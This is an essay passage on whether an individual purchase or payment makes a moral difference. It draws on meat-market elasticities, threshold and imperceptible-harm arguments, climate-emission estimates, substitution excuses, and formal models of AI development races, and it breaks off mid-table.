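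The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price goes up by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the corresponding percentage for purchases, and it is negative because people buy less of something that costs more. Suppose the price falls by a small percentage x. Output falls by x times the supply elasticity, and the remaining customers' purchases rise by x times the demand elasticity with its minus sign removed. These two changes must together account for everything that the departing buyers gave up. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* reaches the same result from supply and demand curves:

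fall in output = fall in demand × supply elasticity / (supply elasticity − demand elasticity)

If supply doesn't respond to price at all, the fraction is zero, and other people eat everything the departing buyers would have eaten. If supply responds very strongly, the fraction is close to one.

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated this fraction for several American products in their book *Compassion, by the Pound*. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, reproduces the figures from a draft:

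| Product | Fall in total output for each unit that people give up |
|---|---|
| Milk | 0.56 |
| Beef | 0.68 |
| Veal | 0.69 |
| Pork | 0.74 |
| Chicken | 0.76 |
| Eggs | 0.91 |

More recent elasticities can give a much lower estimate. *A Microeconomic Assessment of the US Retail Beef Market* (Coffey and Tonsor, 2025) uses a demand elasticity of −0.479 and a supply elasticity of 0.12. The formula then gives 0.12/0.599, or about 0.2, so giving up a pound of beef would cut output by about a fifth of a pound instead of two-thirds. With that demand elasticity, the supply elasticity would have to be about 1 to reproduce the older estimate.

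Part of the gap may be due to the short period studied. Coffey and Tonsor were explaining year-to-year price changes, and ranchers need more than a year to build up a herd. McMullen and Halteman expect the fraction to approach one in the long run, when farmers can leave the industry and put their land to other uses. But they admit that long-run supply is hard to measure and that they have no accurate studies of particular industries to cite.

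The same uncertainty affects chicken. *Updated Overview of KSU Domestic Meat Demand Indices* (Tonsor 2026) uses a demand elasticity of −0.339. With that value, a supply elasticity of 1 would give a fraction of 0.75, close to Norwood and Lusk's figure, and a supply elasticity of 5 would give 0.94. The fraction would be near zero only if the industry hardly responded to prices, even over several years.

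### From a million purchases to one

The formula alone does not answer Budolfson's objection. Because it treats supply and demand as smooth lines, it assumes the point in dispute, which is that buying one chicken has the same proportional effect as buying a million. Isaacs and colleagues start from Norwood and Lusk's figure of 0.76, which implies that a million extra purchases across the United States in a week would add about 760,000 chickens. They then offer two arguments that a single purchase has nearly its share of that effect.

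The first is that the million purchases add an average of 0.76 of a chicken each, so the first purchase can add almost nothing only if later ones add much more. But a million purchases spread across the country come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if a purchase did nothing now but would do a great deal if two or three more people shopped at the same store, or if people in other states bought more chicken.

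The second argument works however sudden Budolfson supposes the jumps in production to be. Suppose a shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even this fairly precise forecast makes any two totals within a million of each other almost equally likely. Since she can't tell where she is between the jumps, her expected effect must be close to the average over that million. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that the remaining unevenness in her forecast could lower it by at most 0.08, leaving at least 0.68 of a chicken, provided that a million extra purchases would never be expected to add more than two million chickens. If the market-wide figure were only 0.2, as it appears to be for beef on the recent numbers, the minimum would be just 0.12.

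They also answer the worry that a purchase's effect gets lost before it reaches the farm. If only one in ten changes in shops' orders reached wholesalers, and only one in ten of the wholesalers' messages reached farms, a single purchase would have 1% of the expected effect it would otherwise have. The same would be true of a million purchases. But chicken production has risen along with consumption for decades, so the supply chain can't be losing nearly all of these messages.

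This does not help with Richard's customers, who know his sales very precisely compared with the distance to his threshold. But even a long sales record may leave more doubt than it seems to. The philosopher Andrew Chignell imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens every month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches. Its sales have stayed within that range for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches there still raises the expected order by more than 0.08 of a chicken. A longer record would lower this figure.

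They think the exact number hardly matters for chicken. Reducing the effect from one chicken to a quarter would be like shortening a bird's forty days on a factory farm to ten, and they don't believe that would make the meal worth it. Hedden likewise suggests that an effect of 0.01 of a chicken could be enough to outweigh the pleasure of a meal, if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred meals. An AI customer can't dismiss a factor of four or a hundred so easily, because she is much less sure how bad the race is.

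### When the average effect is a fair guide

Richard's business illustrates how uncertain a buyer must be for the threshold argument to work. Suppose he prints another 5,000 shirts whenever sales pass 8,000, 13,000, 18,000, 23,000 and so on. If a customer expects sales of 15,000 with a standard deviation of 3,000, adding up the chances that her purchase triggers each print run gives an expected effect of almost exactly one shirt. With a standard deviation of 500, the expected effect drops to about a thousandth of a shirt. If she instead expects sales of 13,000, which is a threshold, with the same standard deviation of 500, it is about four shirts. As a rough rule for evenly spaced thresholds, the average effect is close to her expected effect once the standard deviation of her forecast is at least half the distance between thresholds.

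She must also know that production responds to changes in sales near their present level. The average effect of all purchases can mislead her, because it includes the first purchases, which may have persuaded the producer to go into business. She needs the average effect over the range of sales totals she considers possible. For example, a company might have needed its first million subscribers to convince investors that people would pay, but might respond much less to its ten-millionth.

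The woman with the $20 subscription easily meets the requirement of ignorance. If the invented company from the threshold argument has about 10 million subscribers and reviews its plans at every 100,000, a standard deviation of 50,000 in her estimate of the total is enough, which is only half of 1% of subscribers. Few customers could predict the total that closely. But to know whether the company would buy less computing power if 100,000 subscribers left, she also needs evidence about how it decides what to spend.

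## Differences too small to notice, and the climate debate

Votes and chickens come in whole numbers, so in a long enough series one must tip the result. But each payment to a company in a technology race might make the race only slightly faster or slightly less careful, without changing anything a person could notice. No payment would then be decisive, so a customer would not have even a small chance of making a decisive one.

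### Beans and electric shocks

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave a well-known example of this kind in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village and tie up a hundred tribesmen, and each bandit eats one man's plate of 100 baked beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Glover notes, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), that nobody can detect the pleasure of one bean more or less. Each bandit can therefore say that he has not noticeably harmed anyone, yet the tribesmen go just as hungry as before.

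Glover thought the bandits were fooling themselves. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, he held that an undetectable contribution to a detectable harm counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. He called this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit takes 100 beans each week, so he does one lunch's worth of harm each time.

Glover meant the principle for harms that build up gradually, and dividing the total can give badly wrong answers in other cases. Kagan borrows a case from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. If each of the five gets credit for five lives, joining the group seems better than saving a single stranger elsewhere, even when the other four are already there and joining would save nobody.

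Parfit's harmless torturers are a harder case than the bandits, because a stolen bean is missing from the plate, whereas pain seems to be nothing more than what the victim feels. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, describes a victim wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and a thousand torturers who each turn the dial up by one notch. The victim starts in no pain and ends in agony, even though he can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings.

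Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, shows that such cases set four plausible claims against each other:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on what that act changes, given what everyone else does.
- An act is wrong only if it can be expected to cause harm that somebody experiences.
- There are cases in which no single contribution changes anyone's experience, though all of them together cause harm.
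- Every contribution to such a harm is wrong.

These claims can't all be true. Glover drops the requirement that somebody experience the harm. Parfit stops judging acts one at a time and holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Kagan denies that such cases exist. A customer who relies on the inefficacy argument keeps the three claims they reject and concludes that her contribution isn't wrong.

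### Whether some step must make things worse

Kagan gives each torturer a switch instead of a turn of the dial, and argues as follows:

1. When nobody has flipped a switch, the victim says that he is not in pain.
2. When everybody has, he says that he is.
3. If no switch ever changed how he felt, his answer after each one would be the same as before it, and he would still say at the end that he was not in pain.
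4. So at least one switch changes how he feels.

The change can be small. The victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Or he might be unable to tell setting 66 from setting 67 when he compares them directly, yet notice that only setting 67 feels different from no current. Kagan concludes that the torturers case involves many small thresholds, so the threshold argument applies to it as it does to the shopper's case.

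Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that Kagan's argument has two versions and that both fail. Barnett summarizes the reply in *No Free Lunch*. The first version, about the pain itself, resembles the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet enough grains do make a heap. Not everyone concludes that a single grain must make the difference, so Kagan can't simply assume that a single switch must. The second version is about the victim's answers, which do have to change at some switch. But Nefsky asks why his answers should match his sensations perfectly. For example, damage to his body might affect what he says without affecting what he feels.

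In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) partly agrees with Kagan, arguing that all these cases contain a threshold on the leading theories of vagueness. But people may be unable to perceive that threshold, and Kagan thinks that only perceptible differences in pain matter.

Hedden repairs the argument by comparing how painful the settings are, without relying on the victim's reports. If one setting is exactly as painful as a second, and the second is exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. But the last is far more painful, so at least one switch affects the pain. The argument doesn't require a sharp boundary between pain and no pain, because it concerns only how much pain there is.

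The victim may never be able to tell which switch made the pain worse. Hedden compares pain to temperature, which can differ between two objects even when a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Kagan found it hard to believe that pain could get worse without the victim noticing. Hedden answers by imagining an animal that feels many levels of pain but can't compare them. It would be very odd to say that severe pain is no worse for this animal than slight pain, so a difference in pain can matter even for a creature that can't detect it.

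Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without a series of tiny steps. Ten thousand identical, thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, or a pint, at the top. Suppose that a single drop never affects anyone's thirst. Then total suffering falls if the traveller at the bottom goes to the top and everyone else moves down a step. She gains almost a pint, and each of the others loses a drop that supposedly makes no difference. But there is still one identical traveller on every step, so total suffering is unchanged. If they moved this way 10,000 times, total suffering would have to fall each time, yet everyone would end up where they started. A drop must therefore make some difference.

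These arguments do not settle whether every contribution has a tiny effect or only an occasional one has a larger effect. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a reply to Nefsky, points out that the expected difference is about the same either way.

### Outcomes that are on a par

Hedden's argument shows that some step leaves things not exactly as good as before, which is weaker than showing that some step makes them worse. Suppose someone is offered a job in philosophy and a job in journalism and finds neither better than the other. If the jobs were exactly equal, another $100 a year would make the philosophy job better, but it usually doesn't. Philosophers say that two such options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal.

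Parity can arise when several things matter and there is no exact rate for trading one against another. Hedden illustrates this with a variant of the torture case in which each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes it from burning to throbbing or back again. A slightly stronger burning pain may be neither better nor worse than a slightly weaker throbbing one. If so, each state is on a par with the one before it, and no torturer makes things worse by flipping his own switch, although the last state is far worse than the first.

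The original torturers can't say this, because their victim feels only one kind of pain. But Hedden thinks climate change may involve parity, since a little more warming makes some people less comfortable and others more comfortable. The same could be true of AI, since a model that comes out slightly sooner might help one person recover from an illness and another commit fraud.

Hedden's way out is to consider every reasonable way of settling the comparisons that parity leaves open. Let V(k) be the value, on one such way, of the outcome in which k people flip their switches. Suppose there are n people, and one of them thinks that any number of the others from 0 to n − 1 is equally likely to flip. For this person,

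expected value of not flipping − expected value of flipping = (V(0) − V(n)) / n

Every outcome in between is equally likely whether or not she flips, so those outcomes cancel. That leaves only the comparison between nobody flipping and everybody flipping, and everybody flipping is clearly worse. Flipping therefore comes out worse however one settles the other comparisons. On a view called Prospectism, this makes it wrong to flip. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival principle, under which a person who is certain that neither option will bring about a better outcome may choose either.

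Nobody is as uncertain as this calculation requires, and Hedden accepts that with more information the answer depends on the details. But the same cancellation works over a narrower range. If an AI customer thinks that every number of other subscribers from 10 million to 11 million is equally likely, she only needs to compare a world with 10 million subscribers to one with 11 million. Parity helps her only if she can't say which of those two worlds is worse.

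### The Sunday drive

Most of the recent argument about imperceptible effects concerns greenhouse gases. In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that driving a petrol-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun harms nobody. Climate change hurts people through storms, floods, droughts and heat waves, and nobody can trace any of these to one drive. The drive isn't enough to cause them, and they will happen without it. According to *It’s Not My Fault*, a College of Charleston outline of his chapter, he allows that it may be morally better not to drive for fun and denies only that anyone has an obligation not to.

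In 2018 he and Ewan Kingston claimed that individual emissions never make a difference. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020) calls this "deeply bizarre", because the two accept that large amounts of gas do harm and that large amounts consist of small ones. If some harm requires a minimum amount of gas, the molecule that completes that amount makes a difference. Being unable to trace a flood to a particular drive is also a weak reason to think that the drive has no expected effect, since nobody could trace a larger order of chickens to a particular shopper either.

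The philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions kill or seriously harm one person. He multiplied the average American's share of total emissions, about one two-billionth, by the two billion people he supposed climate change might kill or seriously harm over the next thousand years. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, objects that being responsible for one two-billionth of the suffering of two billion people is less bad than being responsible for all the suffering of one. The spread-out harm resembles that of the bandits' second raid, and Glover would count the two as equally bad. If emissions instead carry a small chance of a serious effect, Kawall's objection is much weaker, because the harm may then fall heavily on a few people.

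In *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?*, Hiller applies Nolt's estimate to a single drive. If Nolt is right, a kilogram of carbon dioxide causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm to someone. A 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kilograms, so its expected harm is about six hours, or one ruined afternoon. A reader who doubts that 100,000 ruined afternoons are as bad as one ruined life can instead treat the drive as a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining a life.

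Both estimates divide a total harm by the amount of gas that causes it, so they give an average effect. Hiller accepts that harm doesn't rise in exact proportion to emissions, but thinks the average is a reasonable estimate of the expected marginal effect because nobody knows where the thresholds are. The average would be a poor estimate if a catastrophe were certain regardless of what any individual did.

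State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, reports Daniel Bressler's calculation that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added to the 2020 rate of emissions would kill one person this century. Three and a half Americans emit roughly that much in their lifetimes. At one death per 4,434 tonnes, Hiller's Sunday drive has about a 1 in 314,000 chance of killing someone. Bressler assumed that emissions would keep rising steeply.

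In *How much harm does each of us do?*, the philosopher John Broome (2021) estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six or seven years if the world responds very weakly to climate change, but by only about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. Broome calls the estimate very tentative. The harm that one person does can thus vary more than tenfold with what everyone else does, even if her own emissions stay the same.

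### If the threshold is only crossed a moment later

Budolfson objects to all these figures. Even if one drive takes the world past some dangerous level of emissions, the world would have passed that level an imperceptible moment later without that drive, because billions of other people are also burning fuel.

Broome replies that a moment can matter because the atmosphere is chaotic. A tiny disturbance can grow until it changes where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Philosophy Now's *Collective Action and Climate Change* makes the same argument. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, answers that the disturbance is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, so the chances cancel. That seems right about chaos alone, since a walk in the park also disturbs the atmosphere and nobody thinks we should avoid walking to prevent hurricanes.

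Broome also points to gradual processes, such as rising seas washing away farmland and a sinking water table making people work harder for water. Nefsky doubts that raising the sea by a trillionth of a metre makes anyone worse off. But enough of these rises together will flood a farm, and Hedden's and Barnett's arguments make it hard to maintain that every one is harmless. One would have to appeal to parity, which is hard to defend here because flooding a farm has little in its favour.

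A delay can also be valuable in itself. Hiller notes that people and other species have more time to adapt if the climate changes more slowly, and that gas emitted earlier may lead to further emissions through feedbacks in the carbon cycle. Nefsky herself allows a small chance that one drive matters. If global emissions peak and then decline, that drive might raise the peak to a dangerous level that the world would otherwise never have reached.

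### Nefsky's dilemma

Nefsky thinks that expected difference gives the wrong answer even if this chance is large enough to count. In her example, Ms. Lavish has a heated indoor pool, flies away for frequent weekend breaks and takes her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, doesn't use air conditioning and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods for a hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, their expected differences are equal. Either the expected harm outweighs the pleasure and both women act wrongly, or it doesn't and neither does. Nefsky finds it implausible that Green's drive is wrong, and equally implausible that Lavish may carry on as she is.

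The same problem arises for AI customers. One man pays for several AI products all year for amusement, and another buys a single month of one product each June. In June the two may pay the same $20 for the same enjoyment. If one of these payments is wrong because of the difference it is expected to make, so is the other.

A defender can reply that Lavish does far more wrong in total, because she does this sort of thing constantly. Nefsky answers that Green's occasional drive isn't wrong at all. She suggests instead that people have what she calls an imperfect obligation to keep their emissions low enough over time, without having to justify every journey. A customer would then need to know how much spending on AI is low enough, but Nefsky's suggestion doesn't specify an amount.

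The dilemma is unlikely to move someone who already judges acts by their expected difference, as Nefsky admits. By stipulation, Green's hike is worth no more to her than Lavish's drive is to Lavish, and in one version she could reach the woods by bus. If her driving does more expected harm than good, it isn't absurd to think she should take the bus.

### A second sooner

Suppose a customer's payment makes a dangerous AI system arrive one second sooner, which is about the effect a subscription had in the example of the invented company. Whether this is a harm depends on how people would have used that second.

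If the system were certain to kill everyone soon after it arrived, each of about eight billion people would lose a second of life, or roughly 250 years in total. Glover would count all 250 years. Someone who thinks a lost second is nothing has to explain why losing a year, which is only 31.5 million seconds, makes people worse off.

A company is more likely to release a model on a planned date than at the first possible second. So most payments wouldn't change the date, but a few might move it by a whole day, as in the threshold argument.

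The extra second could matter far more if people are trying to finish a safeguard before the system arrives. Suppose they are equally likely to finish it at any moment in a given year, and the system is due halfway through that year. Bringing the system forward by a second then has a 1 in 31.5 million chance of making it arrive before the safeguard instead of after. If the safeguard would have saved all eight billion people, the expected loss is about 250 lives, rather than 250 years of life.

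Budolfson's objection is weaker here. Without the payment, the system would still have arrived a second later, funded by other customers, but the safeguard might have been ready by then. But the customer would need to know whether her payment also speeds up work on the safeguard. If it made both arrive a second earlier, their order would not change.

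## "If I do not pay, someone else will"

The estimates so far assume that when a customer withholds $20, the race has $20 less funding. If other money replaces that $20, the race continues exactly as before, regardless of how many thresholds there are or how small a difference can matter. A person who expects this may be thinking of another customer who will take her place, investors who will cover the shortfall, or a rival company that will do what this one would have done.

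Other customers are the least likely to replace the money she stops paying. An AI company can sell a subscription to anyone who wants one, so her cancellation doesn't free a place for someone on a waiting list. Its millions of other customers would have paid whether or not she cancelled. The company could sell her place to someone else only if it were so short of computing power that it had to turn buyers away.

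Investors could cover the revenue lost when a customer cancels if they were willing to fund the next model regardless of what the company earned. But they treat revenue as evidence that people want the product, so the cancellation might slightly reduce how much they invest. Which effect is larger depends partly on how short of money the company is.

The claim about rivals concerns what gets built, regardless of who pays for it. A company that slows down may lose customers and engineers to a competitor, which then finishes a similar system at about the same time.

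### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Venkatesh argues that even if every tiny contribution counts, an act can make no expected difference when someone else would otherwise do something similar with equivalent consequences. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Suppose a shopper buys the chicken that makes Kagan's butcher order another crate, but the man behind her in the queue would have bought it if she hadn't. Her purchase crossed the threshold for a new order, but the butcher would have ordered the crate without her. It doesn't matter that she doesn't know where the thresholds are, because total sales are the same whether or not she buys.

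*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) gives a more realistic case. A rich warlord buys weapons for child soldiers, and the number he buys depends on his strategy and on how many children he can find. If one dealer refuses to sell to him, another will sell to him instead. The price may rise slightly, but the warlord would probably cut his personal spending and buy just as many weapons.

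Pre-emption is easy to confuse with overdetermination, in which several causes are present and any one would be enough to produce the effect. Pinkert's example is two factories, owned by Ann and Ben, that release waste into the same river. The waste from either factory alone would kill all the fish and ruin a community of 100 people downstream. If only one owner switched to a cleaner process, that factory would go out of business and its 100 workers would lose their livelihoods, but the fish would still die.

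Ben's waste is in the river whatever Ann does. If she stopped, the river would contain less poison, but just as many fish would die. If she had some doubt that Ben's waste was lethal by itself, she could expect to do some good by stopping. But if a third factory was certain to open as soon as she stopped and release the same waste, that doubt would be irrelevant, because the amount of poison would not change.

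A customer who says that the company has plenty of money without her is describing overdetermination. Her cancellation still lowers its revenue, so the threshold argument applies to her. If someone else would replace her money, the case is one of pre-emption, and the threshold argument does not apply. Venkatesh thinks that writers on climate change have confused the two, and that Broome dismissed the argument from pre-emption partly because of this confusion.

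### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of substitution in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family because they have small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will certainly go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

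Utilitarians judge acts by their results, so they should tell George to take the job. Venkatesh notes that the expected difference he would make gives George no reason to refuse, since someone will do the research either way. George might even slow the research by taking the job, because the other chemist is keener. Williams doubts that the utilitarian answer is right. In his view, it ignores the special responsibility that George has for his own actions, which he doesn't have for the other chemist's.

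The excuse also seems to justify too much. Glover, in a 1975 paper that appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), observes that someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept this as a defence from those who take such jobs, though Glover thinks it is hard to refute if only consequences matter.

Glover mainly replies that taking a job has side effects even when someone else would have taken it. A scientist who refuses a weapons research job can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants may not care how useful their work is. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against weapons research without seeming a hypocrite. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly would mean lying every day, a habit that could spread to the rest of the scientist's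 life.

Some of this applies to AI customers. Someone who cancels can spend the $20 on something else and criticise the company without her friends asking why she pays for it. But Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no other prospects might still do better to take the job. Williams is more suspicious of appeals to side effects, because people accept implausible ones when these lead to a respectable answer.

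Someone who distrusts this accounting may prefer what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person could let lies enter the world, and even rule it, but not through him. A person who accepts the principle can still think weapons research is wrong because of its results, but she also cares whether she is the one who brings them about, so she would conclude that George should refuse.

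Glover rejects it, mainly because other people may suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean. In another of Williams's cases, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. Glover thinks we admire people who can't bring themselves to kill and then mistakenly infer that they were right to refuse.

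This objection has much less force against the AI customer. If someone else would fully replace her $20, her cancelling doesn't make the race worse, and she is the only one who loses by keeping her hands clean, because she gives up a useful tool. But the principle doesn't settle whether paying a monthly subscription counts as bringing about a dangerous race.

If an AI company builds dangerous systems because a less careful company would otherwise build them, its position is more like George's than its customers' is. But George takes a job that would otherwise go to someone else, whereas a new company may add a competitor without removing the one it feared. To use George's excuse, the new company has to show that its entry leads the careless company to do less.

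### When someone replaces only part of the money

Full substitution is the extreme case. If other money replaces a withheld dollar with probability r and does the same harm, then

expected difference = (1 − r) × expected difference without substitution

In the example of the invented AI company, cancelling a year's subscription was worth $10,000 if a day's delay was worth $1 billion. That falls to $1,000 if r is 0.9 and $100 if r is 0.99, and it reaches zero only if replacement is certain. So a customer who thinks someone else will probably pay can't conclude that her payment makes no expected difference.

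Venkatesh makes the same point about greenhouse gases. If people are going to burn every available barrel of oil, one person's restraint leaves more for others. If a government caps emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, the permits that one firm no longer needs go to another. Neither mechanism fully offsets a reduction, since some fuel may stay in the ground and many emissions need no permit. So cutting one's own emissions by a tonne will reduce total emissions, but probably by less than a tonne. If so, Broome's estimate that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm is too high. Some environmentalists buy permits and never use them, which prevents anyone else from emitting that gas.

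The replacement can also be more or less harmful than the original. If the original act does harm h and its replacement would do harm h′, then

expected difference = h − r × h′

In George's case r is 1 and h′ is larger than h, so taking the job reduces the harm. Suppose a customer pays a careful company, and there is an 80% chance that her money would otherwise go to a rival that does one and a half times as much harm with it. Her payment changes the expected harm by h − 0.8 × 1.5h, or −0.2h, which is a slight reduction. If the rival is equally harmful, her payment adds 0.2h of expected harm. The excuse therefore depends on evidence about how harmful the rival is as well as about where the money would go.

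### Why the excuse is stronger in a race

Chicken farmers aren't racing to raise a bird before anyone else does. By the older US estimates, when people give up chicken, other shoppers make up only about a quarter of the fall in demand. Each bird that farmers don't raise is spared, however many others they raise.

In a race, a competitor may bring about the same outcome even if nobody replaces the customer's money. Suppose the danger depends on when the first system of a certain power arrives. If a customer's payment makes one company a second faster, the system arrives a second sooner only if that company finishes first. If four companies are equally likely to finish first and the payment doesn't affect the other three, the expected effect is a quarter of a second, so r is 3/4.

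Substitution is also likely if companies compete for the same scarce supplies. If chipmakers sell every AI chip they can produce, the chips that one company can't afford will go to another, much like the carbon permits. The companies themselves may be in a similar position to the clothing manufacturers that Venkatesh discusses, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. A manufacturer that paid for better working conditions would lose orders to a harsher competitor, and the workers as a whole would be no better off.

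These considerations raise r, but not to 1. Someone might also fear AI for reasons that have little to do with who finishes first, such as how many powerful systems are in use or how little time there is to test each one. In that case, a company could reduce the danger by slowing down, even if a rival won.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical account of why a race might be dangerous. In its model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

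A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning goes up by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so it also adds x/n to the risk of disaster. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

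s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

A company's excuse that a rival would build the AI anyway looks worse when the company's presence makes the race more dangerous. If one of five teams drops out, someone will still build the AI, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75% because the remaining teams have less reason to cut corners. More teams don't always increase the risk, though. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

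If all the teams know one another's skill, the result depends on the leader's skill advantage over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. This isn't worth doing if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If a customer's money somehow added 0.01 to the runner-up's skill, the chance would rise to 71%, while adding 0.01 to the leader's skill would lower it to 69%. A customer who switches from the leading company to its closest rival could therefore increase the danger in two ways, by withdrawing help from the leader and by helping the runner-up.

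Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger is lowest when no team knows its own skill or any other team's. But each team in their model chooses a safety level only once, so none can slow down and wait to see whether the others follow.

### When one company slows and others follow

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. If that is right, customers might encourage racing more by spreading their spending over several companies than by all giving the same total to one.

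*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. While the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back to a safer pace. At intermediate levels of risk, they might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

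Suppose two equally capable companies would see their profits grow by 20% a year at top speed, while safety research advances half as fast. Slowing down to keep pace with safety research would cut that growth to 10% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies do better by slowing down once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. This calculation counts only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would hold back more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

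A company that pauses can therefore benefit from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. In the equation for partial substitution, r is negative in this case. If slowing one company by a day leads the other to slow by half a day, r is −0.5 and the total effect is one and a half times what it would be if the rival didn't respond. Likewise, a payment that speeds up one company may also speed up its competitors.

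Companies can respond like this only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that holding back is harder to sustain when companies keep new models hidden until release, because one can build a large lead before the other reacts. Information therefore makes it easier to hold back here, whereas it increased the danger in the 2013 model.

Fernández Domingos and Han could reproduce their players' behaviour with a small set of strategies that depended on the opponent's moves and on who was ahead. Slowing one company might therefore make its rival calmer, but it might also make the slowed company less careful, because that company would then be behind. An AI customer can't be confident that r is negative, but she shouldn't assume that it must be between 0 and 1 either.

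Whether rivals would follow a company that slowed down depends partly on what the company would do if they slowed first. In Pinkert's example, Ann and Ben would each go on polluting even if the other stopped, so neither can improve anything alone. Pinkert thinks their unwillingness to stop even then is a moral fault, but that someone who would stop if the other did is not at fault for polluting in the meantime. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable* agrees that it is pointless to try alone to cooperate with people who are certain to do harm regardless.

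A company that blames its rivals for its pace should therefore be ready to slow down when they do. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. If they meant it, their companies are less able to say that a rival would have taken their place.

### Would China press on?

Americans often make the same excuse about China. Amodei makes a version of it when he warns that authoritarian powers could get the technology first, and Fudenberg and Koh cite the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that a rival would press ahead. The race also has more than two possible competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those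 projects were likely to reach the frontier, but an agreement between two governments wouldn't bind projects in other countries.

On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy that limits public debate. So China may be determined to race partly because the United States is moving fast. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to companies. They also point to proposals under which each country would hold back for fear that the other would sabotage or destroy its data centres.

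*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two countries to argue that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much worse it is to come second. A country's safety level is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses.

To see how this could work, suppose the two countries are evenly matched, and that racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The best choice then depends on W:

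| Cost of coming second (W) | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.21 | Pause, whatever the other does |
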